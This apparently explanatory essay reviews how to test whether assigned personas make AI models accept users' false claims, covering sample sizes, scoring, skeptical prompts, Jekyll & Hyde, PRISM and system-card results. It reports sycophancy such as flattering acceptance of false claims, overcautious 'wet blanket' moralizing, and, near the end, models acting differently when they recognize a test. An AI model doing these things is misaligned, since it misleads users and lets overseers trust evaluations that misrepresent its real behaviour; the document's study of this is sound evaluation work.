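Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, or power. The result is (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.2² ≈ 93 false claims, in addition to the true claims. Smaller effects require far more messages, about 600 per condition to detect a rise from 22% to 29%, which is roughly the average effect of a matched user profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study.

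The formula assumes that each condition uses different claims. If both use the same claims, the developer can count only those where the model's verdict changed. Suppose that for every 100 false claims, the coach persona leads the model to accept 25 it had rejected and reject 5 it had accepted. The net rise is still 20 points, but 57 claims are now enough. If the answers in the two conditions were unrelated, using the same claims would not reduce the number needed, so 93 is a sensible target for a developer who doesn't know in advance how closely the answers will be related.

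Counting the answers that change also shows effects that can't be seen in average accuracy. On a set of mathematical word problems, Kim and colleagues found that a persona corrected 15.75% of a model's answers and turned another 13.78% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points, although the persona changed whether the answer was right on nearly 30% of the questions.

By the formula, a test with 20 claims per condition has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 50%. Nova Lite's rise from six accepted claims to ten in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was therefore inconclusive, with a one-sided p-value (the probability of a rise at least this large by chance) of about 0.17. Pairing would not have made the result conclusive, because even if the persona had only added errors, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the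 time.

A developer who tries several wordings of the coach prompt should use one set of claims to choose the best wording and another to test it, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. Kelkar and colleagues similarly used half of the questions to choose how strongly to steer their models and the other half for testing.

### Scoring the answers

Kelkar and colleagues' check on true and false claims also shows how much the scoring method matters. Their original program searched Qwen's replies for keywords and passed only 12 of the 16 replies from the unsteered model. When an AI reviewer looked for the correct fact instead, all 16 passed. The program had treated some correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained the words "As an AI". In another condition, it marked as hedging a reply that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. However, the reviewer knew which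 condition each reply came from, so a blinded judge would be less open to bias.

If the model picks from a list of options, their order can also affect its answer. Kelkar and colleagues found that Gemma chose option A 93% of the time on their questions, so they presented each question in both orders.

The developer should also test the finished product. Most researchers reach models through an API, a connection that lets a program send prompts directly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which studied sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions, found large differences between the API and the chat interface. It also found that some conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behavior developed very differently from turn to turn. A test of single replies would miss a coach persona that corrects a user at first but gives in three messages later.

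### Telling the model not to stereotype

One possible remedy is to add a sentence to the persona prompt that forbids the side effect. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta and colleagues tried 12 such changes on GPT-3.5, using two pairs of personas and four subjects per pair. The table averages some of their results over the four subjects. Each figure is the relative amount by which one persona scored below the other.

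| Change to the prompt | Disabled below able-bodied | Religious below atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Do your best within the confines of the role | 51% | 71% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25% | 59% |
| Make the persona "an expert in the subject" | 50% | 20% |
| Name the expertise, such as "historian" | 6% | 1% |

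Gupta and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that general instructions had little or no effect. Telling the model to assume the role is as competent as any human nearly halved the gap for the disabled persona, though it widened the gap for the religious one. Results also varied by subject. Of the two requests to avoid stereotypes, one cut the disabled persona's gap in college mathematics from 37.5% to 5.9% and the other reversed it, but the gap in world history stayed above 60% with both, which a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

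Naming the expertise in both personas of each pair nearly closed both gaps. A disabled historian scored about as well as an able-bodied historian, but this comparison doesn't show whether either matched the model without a persona. The method also requires the developer to know the subject in advance. Some tasks need several kinds of expertise at once, such as Gupta and colleagues' example of a poem that explains magnetism to a five-year-old.

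The model dates from 2023, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on a current one. The questions also contained no claims by a user, so the experiment didn't test whether any of these sentences would make a model reject true claims. A drawback of "Don't refuse" is that a character would have to answer even when it shouldn't know the answer.

### Skeptical personas

Zhang and colleagues used a Skeptic persona to instruct the model to question assumptions, point out flaws and "prefer correctness over politeness". With this persona, Nova Lite accepted one of 20 false claims (5%), down from six (30%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate stayed at 15%. Nova Lite's improvement is promising but needs a larger test, since the one-sided p-value is 0.046 and the two-sided one is 0.09.

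All 20 claims were false, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored higher than the Skeptic. The Skeptic prompt tells the model not to accept claims at face value, and that instruction applies equally when the user is right. Jain and colleagues wrote a more careful version as a contrast to their agreeable characters. It tells the model to correct people "when someone states something incorrect" and to hold its position if it believes that position is correct. These conditions should make the model less likely to contradict users who are right, but nobody has compared the two wordings on true claims.

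The closest evidence is a check by Kelkar and colleagues, which used steering instead of prompts. The Skeptic and Judge personas passed. However, only eight of the 16 claims were true, so a model that rejected 31% of true claims would still accept all eight about 5% of the time. The Devil's Advocate persona gave unclear answers on one true claim and two false ones.

A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma towards Scientist or Contrarian reduced its sycophancy, whereas Qwen became less sycophantic when the researchers steered it away from those roles. A skeptical prompt that works on one model may similarly need to be tested again on another.

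Other additions to the prompt may work without a persona. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three worked examples lowered Nova's rate from 30% to 15%, while asking it to reason step by step raised the rate to 35%. These changes amount to three claims and one claim, so they mainly justify including worked examples in a larger test. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* recommends adding a sentence such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy" to agreeable personas, but its experiment compared characters and did not test that advice.

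### A skeptical layer under a friendly one

A developer may want the Skeptic's caution without its manner. Zhang and colleagues propose a system prompt with two layers. The lower layer would tell the model to "Question assumptions and point out flaws before agreeing with any claim", and the upper layer would set the style the user asked for, such as "Be creative and enthusiastic". Although they did not test this, they expect the model to follow the lower layer when the two conflict, because it directly specifies how to treat claims, while the upper layer only describes a temperament.

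Some evidence counts against their prediction. Their conscientious persona included a direct instruction to double-check everything, yet Nova accepted more false claims with it than without a persona. Ji and colleagues also found that roles made eight models worse at obeying explicit constraints. To test the proposal, a developer would need to compare four prompts: one with neither layer, one with only the skeptical layer, one with only the friendly layer, and one with both. If the model accepted 5% of false claims with the skeptical layer alone and 20% with both, the friendly layer would have undone much of the benefit. The developer would also have to check whether users still find the assistant friendly when it opens with objections.

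Zhang and colleagues judge whether a model is safe to customize by subtracting its lowest sycophancy rate across all personas from its highest. They count a difference under 10 points as safe. With 20 claims, a stable model can easily fail this test. If its true rate were 30% under all seven of their conditions and its answers were independent, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 28 points. The rule also counts improvements against a model, since the Skeptic's low rate accounts for 25 of Nova's 45 points. The largest increase over the rate without a persona would be a better measure, provided the test is big enough.

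### Answering twice and choosing

Another approach is to generate answers with and without a persona and choose between them. Kim and colleagues' method, Jekyll & Hyde, first asks the model to name a job suited to the question, such as mathematician. The model then solves the question once in that role and once without a role. Next, acting as a judge, it works through the problem itself and picks the better solution. Because models often favor an answer for its position, the judge repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts disagree, it tries again, and if they still disagree after a set number of attempts, the method returns "Can't answer".

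Kim and colleagues report an average gain of 9.98 percentage points over GPT-4 with no persona on 12 sets of reasoning questions. The table averages the published accuracies over the 12 sets and also includes the persona on its own.

| Model | No persona | Persona | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2% | 84.7% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% | 78.4% | 80.3% |

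Answering twice and choosing between the answers therefore adds only 1.5 to 1.9 points to what the persona achieves alone. About three-fifths of GPT-4's total gain comes from one task, joining the last letters of several words. GPT-4 scored 19.8% on it without a persona and 93.0% with Jekyll & Hyde. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 86.4% without a persona, so GPT-4 probably mishandled the plain prompt. GPT-4 gained an average of 4.2 points on the other 11 datasets.

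The small improvement over a persona does not seem to come only from extra runs. On the mathematical word problems, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with Jekyll & Hyde, compared with 73.2% when it answered several times in the role and the most common answer was chosen, which took more runs. Jekyll & Hyde still needed about four runs per question in these comparisons, and it cannot help when both solutions are wrong. It would also suit a coaching persona poorly, because the coach's voice would disappear whenever the answer without the persona was chosen.

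The test questions were reasoning problems with no user opinion, so the results don't show how the method would handle a user's true or false claims. The judge is told to consider only correctness, which should help. But it also reads the user's message, so a confident false claim could bias the judge as well as both solutions.

### Training a model to use a persona selectively

Hu and colleagues built PRISM to keep the benefits of expert personas without making the model less accurate. PRISM trains the model to answer as if it had a persona only where this seems to help, so the prompt doesn't need to include one.

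The model first writes questions that might suit each of 12 personas. It then answers each question twice, with the matching persona and without one. Next, it compares the two answers in both orders, and the persona's answer counts as better only if it wins both times. The researchers use these results to train a gate to predict from a question whether the persona will help. Finally, they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning persona answers without the persona in the prompt.

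For a question x, the gate computes

R(x) = σ(w · h(x))

where h(x) is the list of activations at the end of the question after the model's first layer, w is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the adapter is switched on. Otherwise, the original model answers. The adapter changes only later layers, so the gate receives the same activations either way.

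The next table compares the default model, the model with a matched expert persona in its prompt, and PRISM, in that order. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.56, 7.53, 7.76 | 71.7%, 69.0%, 71.7% | 60.3%, 67.3%, 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.74, 7.16, 8.99 | 59.8%, 58.4%, 59.8% | 85.5%, 87.4%, 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.23, 7.46, 7.76 | 68.4%, 46.3%, 68.4% | 52.9%, 62.0%, 52.9% |

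PRISM preserved accuracy on MMLU questions largely by leaving them to the original model. In Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of harmful requests. Llama's refusals did not improve with PRISM, although a persona in the prompt had produced a 9-point gain. In the two models with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, the gate sent 97.6% and 99.4% of questions to the original model, so PRISM could change few answers.

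The gate may also contribute less than the table suggests. Mistral scored 8.90 on MT-Bench after training without a gate, close to PRISM's 8.99. A developer needs access to a model's weights to use the method, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

PRISM was not tested on how models respond to users' true or false claims. One reason to test this is that PRISM selects its training data by having the model judge its own answers. Mistral chose its persona's answers in most comparisons, even though an outside judge scored them lower. If a model also favors answers that agree with the user, PRISM could make that bias permanent.

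### Developers' own tests

Companies test their models before release, but good results do not guarantee good behavior. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers had felt that its behavior was "slightly off". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust those results over the testers' judgment.

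In its 2026 system card (a public report that includes test results) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both helps detect whether a model has become less sycophantic by becoming harsher. A test with true claims is still needed, because a model can reject a correct statement in a pleasant tone.

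The same card reports a minor regression in how Sonnet 5 handles harmful system prompts. Developers usually put personas in the system prompt, so this result is closer to a persona test than an overall sycophancy result is. But harmful system prompts contain instructions to behave badly, and a supportive coach persona can cause harm without them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes standard tests of user wellbeing, bias and compliance with the company's usage policy, and reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Neither this result nor Sonnet 5's headline sycophancy result includes separate figures for assigned roles, so anyone deploying either model as a supportive coach or a political character would still have to measure the persona's effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence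 of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that the card gives little detail on how, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior.

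A paired test partly protects against this problem, because the model may be equally likely to recognize the test with and without the persona. But if recognizing the test makes it more careful in both conditions, the results could underestimate how often the coach will endorse mistakes in real use. Messages adapted from real users, with their digressions and spelling mistakes, are probably harder to recognize as a test than a list of tidy false claims.
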